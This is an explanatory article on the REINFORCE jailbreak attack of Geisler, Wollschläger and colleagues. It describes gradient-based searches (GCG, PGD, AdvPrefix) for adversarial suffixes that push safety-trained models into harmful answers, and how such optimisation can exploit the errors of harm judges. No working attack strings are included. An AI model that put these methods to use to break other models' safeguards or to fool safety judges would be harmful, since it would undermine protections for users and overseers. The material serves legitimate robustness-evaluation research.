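# REINFORCE adversarial attacks on large language models

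## Optimised jailbreaks and the problem with a fixed target sentence

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, but a computer can also search for them by optimising a number. Most automated attacks have maximised the probability that the model opens its response with a particular compliant sentence. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) proposed maximising the average harmfulness of the responses the model actually gives, as scored by a second model. The attack is named after REINFORCE, the 1992 reinforcement-learning algorithm it is based on. The team of six, from the Technical University of Munich and Google Research, posted the paper in February 2025 and published it that July in the proceedings of the International Conference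 on Machine Learning (ICML). Their main concern was that if researchers take the failure of an attack with a poorly chosen objective as a sign of safety, they may think a model far more robust than it is.

### Safety training and white-box attacks

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

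$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A prompt has a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible responses, and the software running the model must pick one. Always taking the most likely next token gives the greedy response, which is in principle the same every time. Drawing each token according to its probability gives a random sample, and two samples can differ completely. The greedy response is often a fair guide to what the model usually does, but a model can refuse in its greedy response and still comply in some fraction of random samples.

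Language models learn from huge collections of web text, including a good deal that developers do not want repeated. Safety training uses examples and human or automated ratings to teach a model to decline harmful requests, shifting probability away from harmful answers and towards refusals. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, called such methods after-the-fact repair of models that can already produce the harmful content. A jailbreak shifts probability back towards harmful answers by changing only the prompt.

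Anyone who has the model's weights can search for jailbreaks systematically by computing gradients, which measure how the probability of a given output would change if each input token changed slightly. Attacks that rely on this access are called white-box attacks, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, can run them. Researchers want this access because a robust model should refuse harmful requests whatever the prompt, and the best available evidence that it does is that a strong search has failed to find an exception.

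Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, argued that efficient white-box attacks do more good than harm, since developers can use them for training and large-scale testing, while closed assistants are not directly exposed. The point about closed assistants is a little too reassuring, because Zou and colleagues had found that suffixes optimised on small open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1% on Claude.

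### The affirmative objective and two ways to search for it

Zou and colleagues left the harmful request as it stood and appended an adversarial suffix, a run of tokens chosen by search. Their target was a response beginning "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. With $\Phi(x)$ for the set of prompts the attacker may form from the request $x$, this affirmative objective is

$$\tilde{x}^{*}=\arg\max_{\tilde{x}\in\Phi(x)}P(y_{\text{affirmative}}\mid\tilde{x})$$

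In practice the attack minimises the loss $-\log P(y_{\text{affirmative}}\mid\tilde{x})$, which has the same solution.

Zou and colleagues targeted a full opening sentence because a model that has begun to comply will probably continue. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target, since a request has many acceptable answers and the attacker's version may be one the model would hardly ever write. A single word such as "Sure" would be too little, because a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke would also make that word likely. In 2023, their attack drew harmful behaviour from the open model Vicuna 7B on 99 of 100 requests.

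The search method they introduced, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), changes one suffix token at a time. Tokens are discrete, so the attack cannot adjust them gradually by ordinary gradient descent. GCG instead represents each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. This gives a rough estimate, for every position, of which replacements would lower the loss most. GCG shortlists the most promising tokens at each position, draws several hundred one-token changes at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get its true loss, and keeps the best. It then repeats the process from the new suffix. Nearly all the computation goes into checking the candidates, and a typical attack needs more than 100,000 calls to the model. *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026) still builds on GCG, but divides the same amount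 of computation among many short searches instead of using it on one long one.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), long the default attack on image classifiers, avoids having to choose between discrete tokens at each step. In the version that Geisler and colleagues built for language models in 2024, each position in the prompt can hold a blend of tokens, such as 0.7 of one and 0.3 of another, with non-negative weights that sum to one. The model can process such a blend, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust every position at once. After each step, one correction restores valid weights and another pushes each blend towards a single token, because an attacker has to submit real text. The attack then takes the heaviest token at each position, measures the loss of the resulting prompt, and keeps the best one so far. PGD matched GCG's results with as little as a tenth of the compute. Its main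 weakness is that a step can change all the weights without changing the real prompt, and many steps may pass before the attack finds a better one.

### Counting successes with HarmBench

Both searches minimise a loss that depends on one target sentence, but an attack's success depends on the entire response, so researchers measure success separately. They usually use HarmBench, a benchmark that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built because earlier papers had used at least nine incompatible set-ups. It contains 510 harmful behaviours. The 2025 paper uses the 200 "standard" ones, which are plain text requests that come with no document or image and don't ask for copyrighted text.

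The attack produces a prompt for each behaviour, the target model generates a greedy response of up to 512 tokens, and a judge classifies whether the response exhibits the behaviour. For the standard behaviours, the judge is a version of Llama 2 13B that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for this task. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the response is judged to exhibit the behaviour. Response length and the number of attempts can both affect this rate. Under the keyword-matching metrics of earlier work, changing the number of generated tokens could move the ASR by up to 30%. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes an ASR averaged over several attempts per request from one that counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds, which is always at least as high. Geisler and colleagues ran one trial per request.

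HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if, for instance, the code it wrote would not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's competence from its safety, but it makes the count generous. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 800 responses to GCG attacks by a stricter standard, which required a response to be complete, on topic and realistic. On Gemma 2, about 10% met this standard, while existing judges counted up to nearly 40% as successes. HarmBench's judge marked a response as unsafe when it merely repeated the target sentence and stopped.

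*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is even more critical. It tested four judges, including HarmBench's, on 6,642 human-labelled responses and found them on average only slightly better than chance. Those responses had all been flagged as harmful by another judge, so the set mostly lacks plain refusals, which judges rarely get wrong. The result therefore describes performance on hard cases rather than on a whole benchmark run. Mazeika and colleagues had themselves warned against grading an attack on the same metric it optimises, which is a problem for any attack that uses a judge's score as its goal.

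### Three faults in the target sentence

The affirmative objective scores only the opening of a response. Geisler and colleagues illustrate this with a GCG attack on Gemma 1.1 7B. The search found a suffix under which the model began with the target sentence more than 60% of the time, a nearly ideal result as measured by the loss. But the model then finished the response harmlessly, "almost mocking the attacker", in the paper's words.

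The 800 labelled responses are better evidence than one example picked by the people proposing the alternative. Zhu and colleagues sorted them by final loss and found that as the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete and off-topic responses took their place, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. They then skipped the search, wrote the target sentence into the model's response and let the model continue. This is equivalent to a loss of zero, yet most of the responses still failed. They suspect that developers had trained newer models to recover after a compliant opening, possibly using this same sentence. Geisler and colleagues expect more such training, since an opening that every attacker uses is an obvious thing to train against.

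The target is also the same whichever model is under attack. Llama 3 tends to begin its answers with "Here" and rarely with "Sure", so an attack that targets "Sure" is partly optimising for an unnatural phrase, which has nothing to do with whether the model will help. When Zhu and colleagues changed "Sure, here" to "Here" in the target and ran GCG again on Llama 3, they got lower losses and a higher success rate. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) also reports that safety-trained models assign very little probability to stock openings, and that forcing one often produces the phrase followed by a refusal.

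The remaining fault is that the objective scores a single string, although the model produces a distribution over many responses. Suppose one suffix gives the target sentence a probability of 60%, but the model always follows it with a harmless ending. Another suffix gives the target sentence a probability of only 1%, but makes the model comply 40% of the time in a thousand other wordings. The affirmative objective scores the first suffix much higher, even though the second is more useful to an attacker. The attacker's success depends on the total probability of all harmful responses, which doesn't necessarily rise or fall with the probability of one opening.

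### Consistency, and why weak attacks flatter defences

Researchers working on image classifiers had met this problem before. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong) and got around all of them. Nearly all the defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks, but those attacks had not been good enough. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about it.

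One recurring mistake was an inconsistent loss function. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. The test is whether the attack could still fail if an optimiser were certain to find the best possible value. If it could, the loss is a poor measure of success. This defect is separate from a loss being hard to optimise, and more computing power does not fix it.

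The affirmative objective fails the test, as an experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows. They doubled the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens, which gives the search more room and reliably lowers the loss. On Llama 2, where most failures were plain refusals, the success rate of ordinary GCG doubled from 13% to 26%. On Llama 3.1 it barely changed (16.8% to 16.5%), and on Gemma 2 it fell from 11.2% to 9.5%. Someone who saw only the Gemma figures could easily conclude that the model withstands even a strengthened attack.

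A low ASR can mean at least two things: the model is robust, or the attack was too weak to show otherwise. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) raised this problem for the attacks of its day. To distinguish the two cases, it built test cases in which brute force had already found a working prompt, then checked whether the attack could find one too. Without some such control, an ASR is at most a lower bound on how breakable a model is, and the gap can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences for language models and exceeded a 90% success rate against most of them, although most had originally been reported to hold attacks to near zero. They mainly used methods that rewrite text directly, and considered gradient-based attacks on prompts still unreliable. A better objective fixes one weakness of gradient-based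 attacks, but does not make searching over tokens any easier.

### AdvPrefix: keeping the target but fitting it to the model

Zhu and colleagues, at Meta, responded to the same faults more conservatively. Their method, AdvPrefix, appeared two months before the REINFORCE paper, and Geisler and colleagues treat it as concurrent work. It still aims at a fixed opening but chooses it separately for each model and request. The candidate openings come from "uncensored" models, typically safety-trained models that someone has further trained not to refuse. AdvPrefix scores each candidate on how often the target model continues it with a full, harmful answer, which it estimates by inserting the opening and sampling continuations. It also scores how likely the opening is before the search begins, because a suffix must be able to elicit it. These criteria conflict, since a longer opening makes a full,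 harmful answer more likely but is harder to elicit, so AdvPrefix combines the scores in a weighted sum. It can also aim at several openings at once, using their combined probability.

AdvPrefix deals with the mismatch between target and model, and partly addresses the other two faults. On Llama 3, it raised GCG's success rate from 14% to 80% in the most favourable setting. Zhu and colleagues also wrote down the ideal objective, the total probability of every harmful response, but set it aside as too computationally demanding. Estimating it means sampling many long responses, whereas computing the probability of an opening takes a single pass through the model. AdvPrefix samples its continuations before the search starts, using a hand-written prompt in place of the suffix yet to be found. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* objects that the pool of openings then stays fixed, even though the model's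 behaviour shifts as the suffix changes. An attack that kept sampling during the search could follow those shifts, provided it could work with very few samples at each step.

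## The expected-reward objective and how its gradient is estimated

Geisler and colleagues replace the fixed target sentence with an average over everything the model might answer. Let $r(y)$ be the reward of a response $y$, a number between 0 and 1 that a judge model assigns, higher for more harmful answers. The attack looks for the prompt

$$\tilde{x}^{*}=\arg\max_{\tilde{x}\in\Phi(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

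where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability under that prompt. "Reward" is the standard word in reinforcement learning, and here it means reward for the attacker. This objective correctly ranks the two suffixes compared earlier: the one that always leads to a harmless ending scores close to 0, and the other about 0.4. Nothing in the formula is specific to jailbreaks. With a reward for false statements, or for material that a model was supposed to have unlearned, the same search would test for those instead.

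Geisler and colleagues chose the mean because it is easy to interpret and leads to a simple estimator, but they note that other statistics are possible. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue for looking at the worst responses, since an attacker can draw many and keep the most harmful. If harm is all or nothing, both goals rank prompts in the same order, because a prompt that succeeds with probability $q$ gives at least one harmful response in $n$ draws with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, which rises with $q$. The rankings can differ when harm comes in degrees. A prompt that always gets a half-harmful answer has a mean of 0.5, while one that gets a fully harmful answer a tenth of the time, and a harmless one otherwise, has a mean of 0.1. Yet the second prompt is over 99% likely to get a fully harmful answer at least once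 in 50 draws. Beyer and colleagues therefore propose an objective that spreads out the model's choice of first token, so that repeated sampling reaches more varied answers. This objective doesn't need a target sentence or a judge during the search.

### From the judge's answer to a probability of harm

HarmBench's judge reads a request and a response and answers "yes" or "no". Its top answer alone would be a crude reward, so Geisler and colleagues use the probabilities behind it. Let $p$ be the judge's probability of "yes" (in its likeliest capitalisation) and $n$ the probability of its likeliest other answer. They define the reward as $\sigma(\log p-\log n)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. This simplifies to

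$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\log p-\log n)}}=\frac{1}{1+n/p}=\frac{p}{p+n}$$

If $p=0.6$ and $n=0.3$, the reward is about 0.67. The reward exceeds 0.5 exactly when "yes" is the judge's top answer, which is also HarmBench's criterion for a successful attack.

Suppose now that $r(y)$ really is the probability that response $y$ is harmful. Then the objective has a direct meaning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}[r(y)]=\sum_{y}P(\text{harmful}\mid y)\,P(y\mid\tilde{x})=P(\text{harmful}\mid\tilde{x})$$

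The best prompt is then the one most likely to get a harmful response. It is also enough for the judge to be calibrated, which is a slightly weaker condition. This means that 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. But the judge has to be calibrated on the responses that each candidate prompt produces, and those keep changing during the search.

A judge that always scored responses at half their true probability of being harmful would still rank prompts correctly. Calibration errors that vary between responses are more serious because they can change the ranking. Suppose one prompt always gets borderline answers, each 60% likely to be harmful, and an overconfident judge scores them at 0.99. Another prompt gets a plainly harmful answer 90% of the time and a refusal otherwise. The judge's average score is 0.99 for the first prompt and 0.90 for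 the second, although the true probabilities are 0.60 and 0.90.

The HarmBench judges do have errors of this sort. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, grouped judgements by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, using a nearly identical way of turning "yes" and "no" into a probability. For the Llama 2 judge, the gap was 15.1% on HarmBench's own responses and 52.5% on another dataset, where they describe anything above 10% as poor. It ranged from 6.4% to 26.7% depending on which model had written the responses. The Center for AI Safety reports that the same judge agrees with human labels on 94.5% of standard validation cases, so a judge can be accurate on a benchmark and still give misleading probabilities. Geisler and colleagues found that its rewards were nearly always close to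 0 or 1, so in practice the objective is close to the probability that the judge will answer "yes".

An optimiser can raise that probability by getting more harmful responses or by finding harmless ones that the judge misreads. *A Coin Flip for Safety* classes GCG with this objective as "explicit judge hacking" for that reason, though it stresses that the method was not designed to exploit judges. The paper measured how well a different judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless responses from Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. JailJudge scored 0.64 on responses to ordinary GCG and 0.48 on responses to the REINFORCE version. The audit covers only responses that another judge had flagged, but a search that maximises a judge's score tends to produce such responses, and errors on them matter most.

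### A policy with frozen weights

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions in a sequence of states to collect reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, each action is the next token, and the policy is the model's next-token distribution. The judge gives a single reward once the response is complete. The attack's objective is the expected reward from the starting state, which is called the value of that state.

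Ordinary training changes the policy by adjusting the model's weights, which alters its behaviour on every prompt. The attacker does not change the weights and can only choose the starting state. Apart from this difference and a reward that favours harmful answers, the mathematics is the same as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of safety training. One can also treat the whole response as a single action. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for training language models because no reward arrives before the response ends. This simpler view gives the same gradient because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

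### Deriving the REINFORCE gradient

GCG and PGD both require the gradient of the objective with respect to the prompt. The average over responses cannot be computed directly because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{640}$ possible responses of 128 tokens. Ordinary backpropagation also cannot pass through the step that selects a discrete token. Geisler and colleagues mention an earlier attack by Wichers and colleagues (2024) that replaced the discrete tokens with a continuous approximation and backpropagated through both the model and the judge.

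REINFORCE avoids the approximation by using the log-derivative identity. Since $\nabla\log P=\nabla P/P$, it follows that $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$. Taking the gradient with respect to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens gives

$$\nabla\sum_{y}P(y\mid\tilde{x})\,r(y)=\sum_{y}r(y)\,\nabla P(y\mid\tilde{x})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla\log P(y\mid\tilde{x})\,\big]$$

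The right-hand side is again an average over the model's responses, so the attacker can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled response, the attack computes how to make that response more likely and multiplies the result by the response's reward. It then adds up these products. The attack needs no gradients through the judge, which only has to return a number.

The derivation treats $r(y)$ as a constant when the prompt changes. If the judge's input included the suffix, the reward would depend directly on the prompt, and the product rule would add a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla r]$. Geisler and colleagues follow HarmBench and give the judge only the original request and the response, so the suffix can affect the score only through the model's response.

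Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE for neural networks with random outputs. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases the expected reward. He adjusted the network's weights, but the result applies to any system that draws its outputs from a distribution with differentiable parameters, including a fixed model with an adjustable prompt.

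The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. *Backpropagation through the Void* (2017) attributes this to REINFORCE using only the final reward of each output, with no information about how the reward would change if the output were different. Ahmadian and colleagues found the noise manageable in training, because a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In an attack, that concentration is initially a hindrance. If a safety-trained model refuses 99% of the time, three random samples will all be refusals in 97% of cases. When those refusals all receive a reward of zero, the estimated gradient is also zero.

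### Comparing each response with the others

Rewards between 0 and 1 are never negative, so the plain formula can only make sampled responses more likely or leave them alone. A mediocre response with a reward of 0.3 gets a push upwards even if the other samples score 0.9. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from each reward fixes this. It doesn't bias the estimate, because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1:

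$$\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla\log P(y\mid\tilde{x})\,]=b\sum_{y}\nabla P(y\mid\tilde{x})=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

This argument, which also appears in the lecture notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229, requires that $b$ not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from. Williams allowed any such baseline but had no theoretical reason to prefer one over another.

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used several samples for the same input and let the others serve as the baseline. They were training a model to find short routes for the travelling salesman problem. Their later presentation, *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020), credits the formula to Mnih and Rezende (2016). With $K$ samples, this leave-one-out baseline gives response $i$ the weight

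$$r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving a sample's own reward out of the baseline keeps the estimate exactly unbiased. Including it would do limited harm, since it only multiplies every weight by $(K-1)/K$. The baseline is attractive for an attack because it needs no second model to predict rewards and no record of past rewards.

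It has one inconvenient property: if all the rewards are equal, every weight is zero and the search has nothing to go on. This is the usual situation at the start of an attack, when every response is a refusal. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a constant of 0.1 to the sum of the other rewards and divide by $K$ instead of $K-1$, as if there were one more response with a reward of 0.1. The weight of response $i$ becomes

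$$w_i=r_i-\frac{0.1}{K}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

and the attack minimises the loss $-\sum_i w_i\log P(y_i\mid\tilde{x})$. With three responses, the weights are:

| Rewards | Leave-one-out weights | Weights with the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.90, −0.45, −0.45 | 0.87, −0.33, −0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.03, −0.03, −0.03 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |

If one of three responses is harmful, the search looks for a prompt that makes that response more likely and the two refusals less likely. If all three are harmless, it makes them all slightly less likely, but the weights don't determine which other responses become more likely instead, so the search may just find different refusals. If all three are harmful, it makes them all more likely, which strengthens a prompt that already works.

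The weights always sum to the average reward minus 0.1, so the overall push is away from the sampled responses when the average is below 0.1 and towards them when it is above. Because the constant is small, the push away from three refusals is only about a ninth as strong as the push towards three harmful responses. The constant adds no bias of its own, since it doesn't depend on the sampled responses.

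### The fixed target as a special case

The older affirmative objective is a special case of the same formula. If the reward is 1 for any response that opens with the target sentence and 0 for all others, the expected reward is the probability of that opening. If the reward is 1 for any of several openings, the expected reward is their combined probability, which is the multi-target version of AdvPrefix.

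If the attack always uses the target sentence as its only response instead of sampling from the model, with a reward of 1 and no baseline, it minimises the same loss as ordinary GCG, $-\log P(y_{\text{affirmative}}\mid\tilde{x})$. Geisler and colleagues therefore describe the affirmative objective as a biased estimator of their own objective. The bias arises because the response and its reward stay the same however the model behaves.

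### Why the objective is consistent only in the limit

If the judge is calibrated, a higher expected reward means a higher probability of a harmful response, so the exact objective is consistent. But this probability applies to randomly sampled responses, while HarmBench grades the greedy response, which can be harmless even when 45% of samples are harmful.

An attack also never has the exact expected reward. The average reward of $K$ independent samples approaches it as $K$ grows, but slowly. For a prompt that succeeds 40% of the time, the typical error is about 28 percentage points with three samples and 5 points with a hundred. If an attack compares that prompt with one that succeeds 45% of the time, it needs about 200 samples from each to bring the typical error in the estimated difference down to the size of the difference itself. This is why Geisler and colleagues call the objective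 "asymptotically" consistent.

The raw loss they compute can also be misleading when compared between steps, because its weights change with every new set of responses. Suppose each of three responses has a log-probability of −50. The loss is −5 if all are refusals and +45 if all are fully harmful, so it is higher when the attack has succeeded, even though the optimiser is trying to lower it. This does not matter within a single step, since GCG compares all its candidate prompts on the same responses with the same weights. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is not strictly consistent, though they found it correlated well with progress, and they suggest that a baseline of zero might make it more consistent. Drawing many random responses would reduce the noise, but they judged that this would take too much computation and instead use at most four responses per step, only one of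 them a random sample.

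## How the objective is built into two attacks

At first, a safety-trained model refuses almost every time, so an attack that only sampled from it would have nothing to reinforce. Attacks that train a second model to write prompts have the same problem. *Learning to Inject* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. It identifies sparse rewards as the central obstacle, because methods that compare attempts with each other learn nothing when every attempt scores zero. To address this, it uses a feedback model to compare each new suffix with the best one so far, so that even failed attempts can be ranked.

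Geisler and colleagues take the simpler approach of supplying an example of a successful response, since an attacker usually has a fair idea of what one would look like.

### Four responses in place of random samples

Each step of the attack uses up to four responses: a seed response, one random sample, the greedy response and the best harmful response found so far.

By default, the seed is HarmBench's target sentence, which ordinary GCG also uses. It can also be an opening chosen by AdvPrefix, or a harmful response that an earlier attack obtained from another model. A judge tends to score a bare opening at zero because it contains nothing harmful yet, so Geisler and colleagues set a minimum reward of 0.5 for the seed, which gives the search a direction from the first step. They also have the model continue the seed greedily, up to the attack's 128-token limit on responses. The minimum applies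 only to the original seed, and the continuation receives the judge's score. The attack can therefore detect when the model writes the target sentence but then doesn't comply, which ordinary GCG cannot.

Geisler and colleagues include the random sample for exploration. They draw it at a reduced temperature, which shifts probability from rare tokens to likely ones. Drawing more samples made little difference once they accounted for the extra computation. The greedy response represents the model's typical behaviour and is also the one HarmBench grades.

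The attack adds the fourth response only after the model has produced something harmful. It stores that response and reuses it in later steps so that a harmful random sample is not lost. It replaces the stored response when a more harmful one turns up, and once the scores are high, it favors longer or more probable responses. The stored response works much like a second seed, except that the attacked model wrote it.

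This collection is a biased sample of the model's behaviour. Only one response in four is random, and even that one comes from a narrowed distribution. The attacker picked the seed in advance, and the stored response may come from a prompt that the search abandoned long ago. Geisler and colleagues note that importance sampling, which reweights each response by how often the model would produce it, could remove much of this bias, but they kept the simpler estimator because it worked. A full correction might also have left the search stuck again, because the model hardly ever produces the seed at the start and the seed's corrected weight would be close to zero. Because of the bias, the attack no longer estimates the probability of a harmful response, and the consistency argument holds only loosely for what it computes.

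### How the seed loses influence

The weights from the previous section show how the attack moves away from its seed. In this example, the seed's reward stays at 0.5 and a harmful response scores 0.9.

| Situation | Seed | Random | Greedy | Stored harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seed scores above zero | 0.467 | −0.200 | −0.200 | none yet |
| The attack has stored a harmful response | 0.250 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0.750 |
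| The greedy response is harmful too | 0.025 | −0.600 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

At first, the search tries to make only the seed response more likely. Storing a harmful response roughly halves the seed's weight, to 0.25, and gives the stored response three times that weight. Once the greedy response is also harmful, the seed has almost no weight. If the random sample then reached 0.9 as well, the seed's weight would be −0.2, and the search would try to make the seed less likely.

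Geisler and colleagues plotted the first 50 steps of one randomly chosen attack on Llama 3 8B, and it follows this pattern. The random sample turned harmful at step 7, and the attack stored it. The greedy response turned harmful at step 17, after which the random samples also became more harmful on average. The loss on the seed fell during the early steps, though the seed never had to become very likely, and rose again once the greedy response was harmful. Measured by the affirmative objective, the attack was therefore getting worse when it had begun to succeed.

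### One step of REINFORCE-GCG

The modified GCG attack first generates the random and greedy responses to the current prompt, and the judge scores them. The attack then computes the gradient of the weighted loss with respect to the prompt's tokens and uses it to build 512 candidate prompts by GCG's usual rule. It computes the loss of every candidate and continues from the one with the lowest loss.

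The last stage keeps the existing responses and their weights fixed and measures how probable each candidate makes them, since generating a new response for each candidate would mean writing hundreds of responses per step. A candidate scores well if it makes a known harmful response more likely or a known refusal less likely. If a candidate would produce a new harmful answer, the attack can detect this only after choosing that candidate and generating again. Geisler and colleagues leave the random sample out of this stage because one improbable response could misdirect the search. Leaving it out also cuts the running time by almost a quarter.

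Two responses can begin with the same words and then diverge into compliance and refusal. Simple weighting would push their shared opening in both directions. The attack instead gives the shared tokens the higher of the two rewards, so it penalises a late refusal only after the two responses diverge. It also gives the first token five times the weight of the 128th, on the reasoning that early tokens matter most when the responses are long and few. Geisler and colleagues call the effect of this second adjustment modest.

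GCG does not improve at every step, so the attack has two safeguards. Once the greedy response is harmful, the search accepts a new prompt only if the greedy response stays harmful. At the end, it returns the best prompt from the whole run instead of the last one, heavily penalizing any prompt whose greedy response is harmless. Geisler and colleagues say they avoided, as far as possible, design choices that help only because HarmBench grades the greedy response. These two rules conflict slightly with that aim, although the greedy response is also the least noisy evidence available.

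### One step of REINFORCE-PGD

PGD works on blends of tokens, but the model's responses have to come from a prompt that someone could type. The modified attack therefore converts the current blend to text, generates responses to that text, and uses them to compute a gradient for the blend. The rest of the step is the same as in ordinary PGD, except that the weighted loss replaces the old one.

A GCG step tests many one-token changes to a single prompt, while a PGD step makes one update to each of several prompts. Geisler and colleagues ran 17 requests in parallel. When a PGD update leaves the text of a prompt unchanged, the attack still generates new responses to it, and the greedy response will be the same as before. After a long run without improvement, PGD returns to the best prompt it has found for that request or borrows a promising one from another request in the batch.

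REINFORCE-PGD ran many requests in parallel, which left less memory for the judge, so it used HarmBench's smaller judge, based on Mistral 7B, during the search. REINFORCE-GCG used the Llama 2 13B judge, which also grades the final result.

### Scoring partial responses

The judge's scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so they show little about whether the attack is making progress. A response that is almost harmful can score the same as a flat refusal. In the GCG version, Geisler and colleagues therefore have the judge score each response after about 20, 40 and 80 tokens as well as at the end. A harmful passage can then receive a reward even if the response later becomes harmless.

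These partial scores also save time. While the greedy response is harmless, the attack compares candidates on only the first 40 tokens of the responses, and it includes more tokens as the greedy response becomes harmful. Scoring a few extra fragments takes much less time than running every candidate on the full length.

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026) offers some independent support for more frequent rewards, although it studies attacks that train a policy to transform prompts. Sparse rewards did better against two of the target models, Qwen and Tiny-aya, but dense rewards did better in every test that added separate filters for prompts and responses, where successes were presumably rarer. This fits the paper's hypothesis that sparse rewards fail against stronger targets because feedback is too infrequent.

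The partial scores helped REINFORCE-GCG less than one might hope. HarmBench's judge often gave short fragments a score of zero, which is reasonable for a judge meant to decide whether a whole response is harmful. Geisler and colleagues therefore gave a short opening the highest score that it or any longer part of the same response received. They suggest that the attack might work better with a judge that gives more informative intermediate scores.

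### Which responses make the difference

Geisler and colleagues added the responses one at a time to a GCG attack on Llama 3 8B to measure what each contributes. The table gives the ASR when the judge is given 128 or 512 tokens of the final response.

| Responses used | ASR at 128 tokens | ASR at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only (ordinary GCG) | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Random sample added | 0.22 | 0.36 |
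| Seed continued to 128 tokens | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Stored harmful response added | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Greedy response added | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The random sample is the part closest to textbook REINFORCE, but adding it to the seed brought no improvement. The gains came from storing a harmful response once one was found and from including the greedy response. The random sample can still help, because the attack has to find a harmful response before it can store one. In the plotted attack, the random sample was the first to turn harmful.

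Geisler and colleagues say they ran their ablations on 50 requests, but the first and last rows are identical to their results on all 200, and neither 35% nor 73% of 50 is a whole number. The middle rows do fit 50 requests. If they used 50, the drop from 0.36 to 0.34 is only one request and the rise from 0.34 to 0.56 is eleven. The last increase, from 0.56 to 0.73, probably compares two different sets of requests, so its size is uncertain.

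### Choosing candidates matters more than proposing them

The modified GCG uses the new objective twice, first in the gradient used to propose candidates and then in the loss used to choose among them. Geisler and colleagues tested the two uses separately on Llama 3 8B. They proposed candidates at random, using the old gradient, or using the new gradient, and chose among them using either the old or the new loss.

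Random proposals were consistently the worst of the three, so the gradient carries some information. But random proposals combined with the new loss still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. When the new loss was used to select among the candidates, the old gradient was sufficient for proposing them. Geisler and colleagues suspect this is because a list of 512 candidates is long enough to usually include a good one, whichever gradient produced it.

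Other work on GCG suggests the same. *ADAPT* (2026) used GCG to find prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside a model, and checked which proposed token substitutions actually helped. Those that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking of the shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and keeps the rest of GCG, including the exact check of each candidate's loss.

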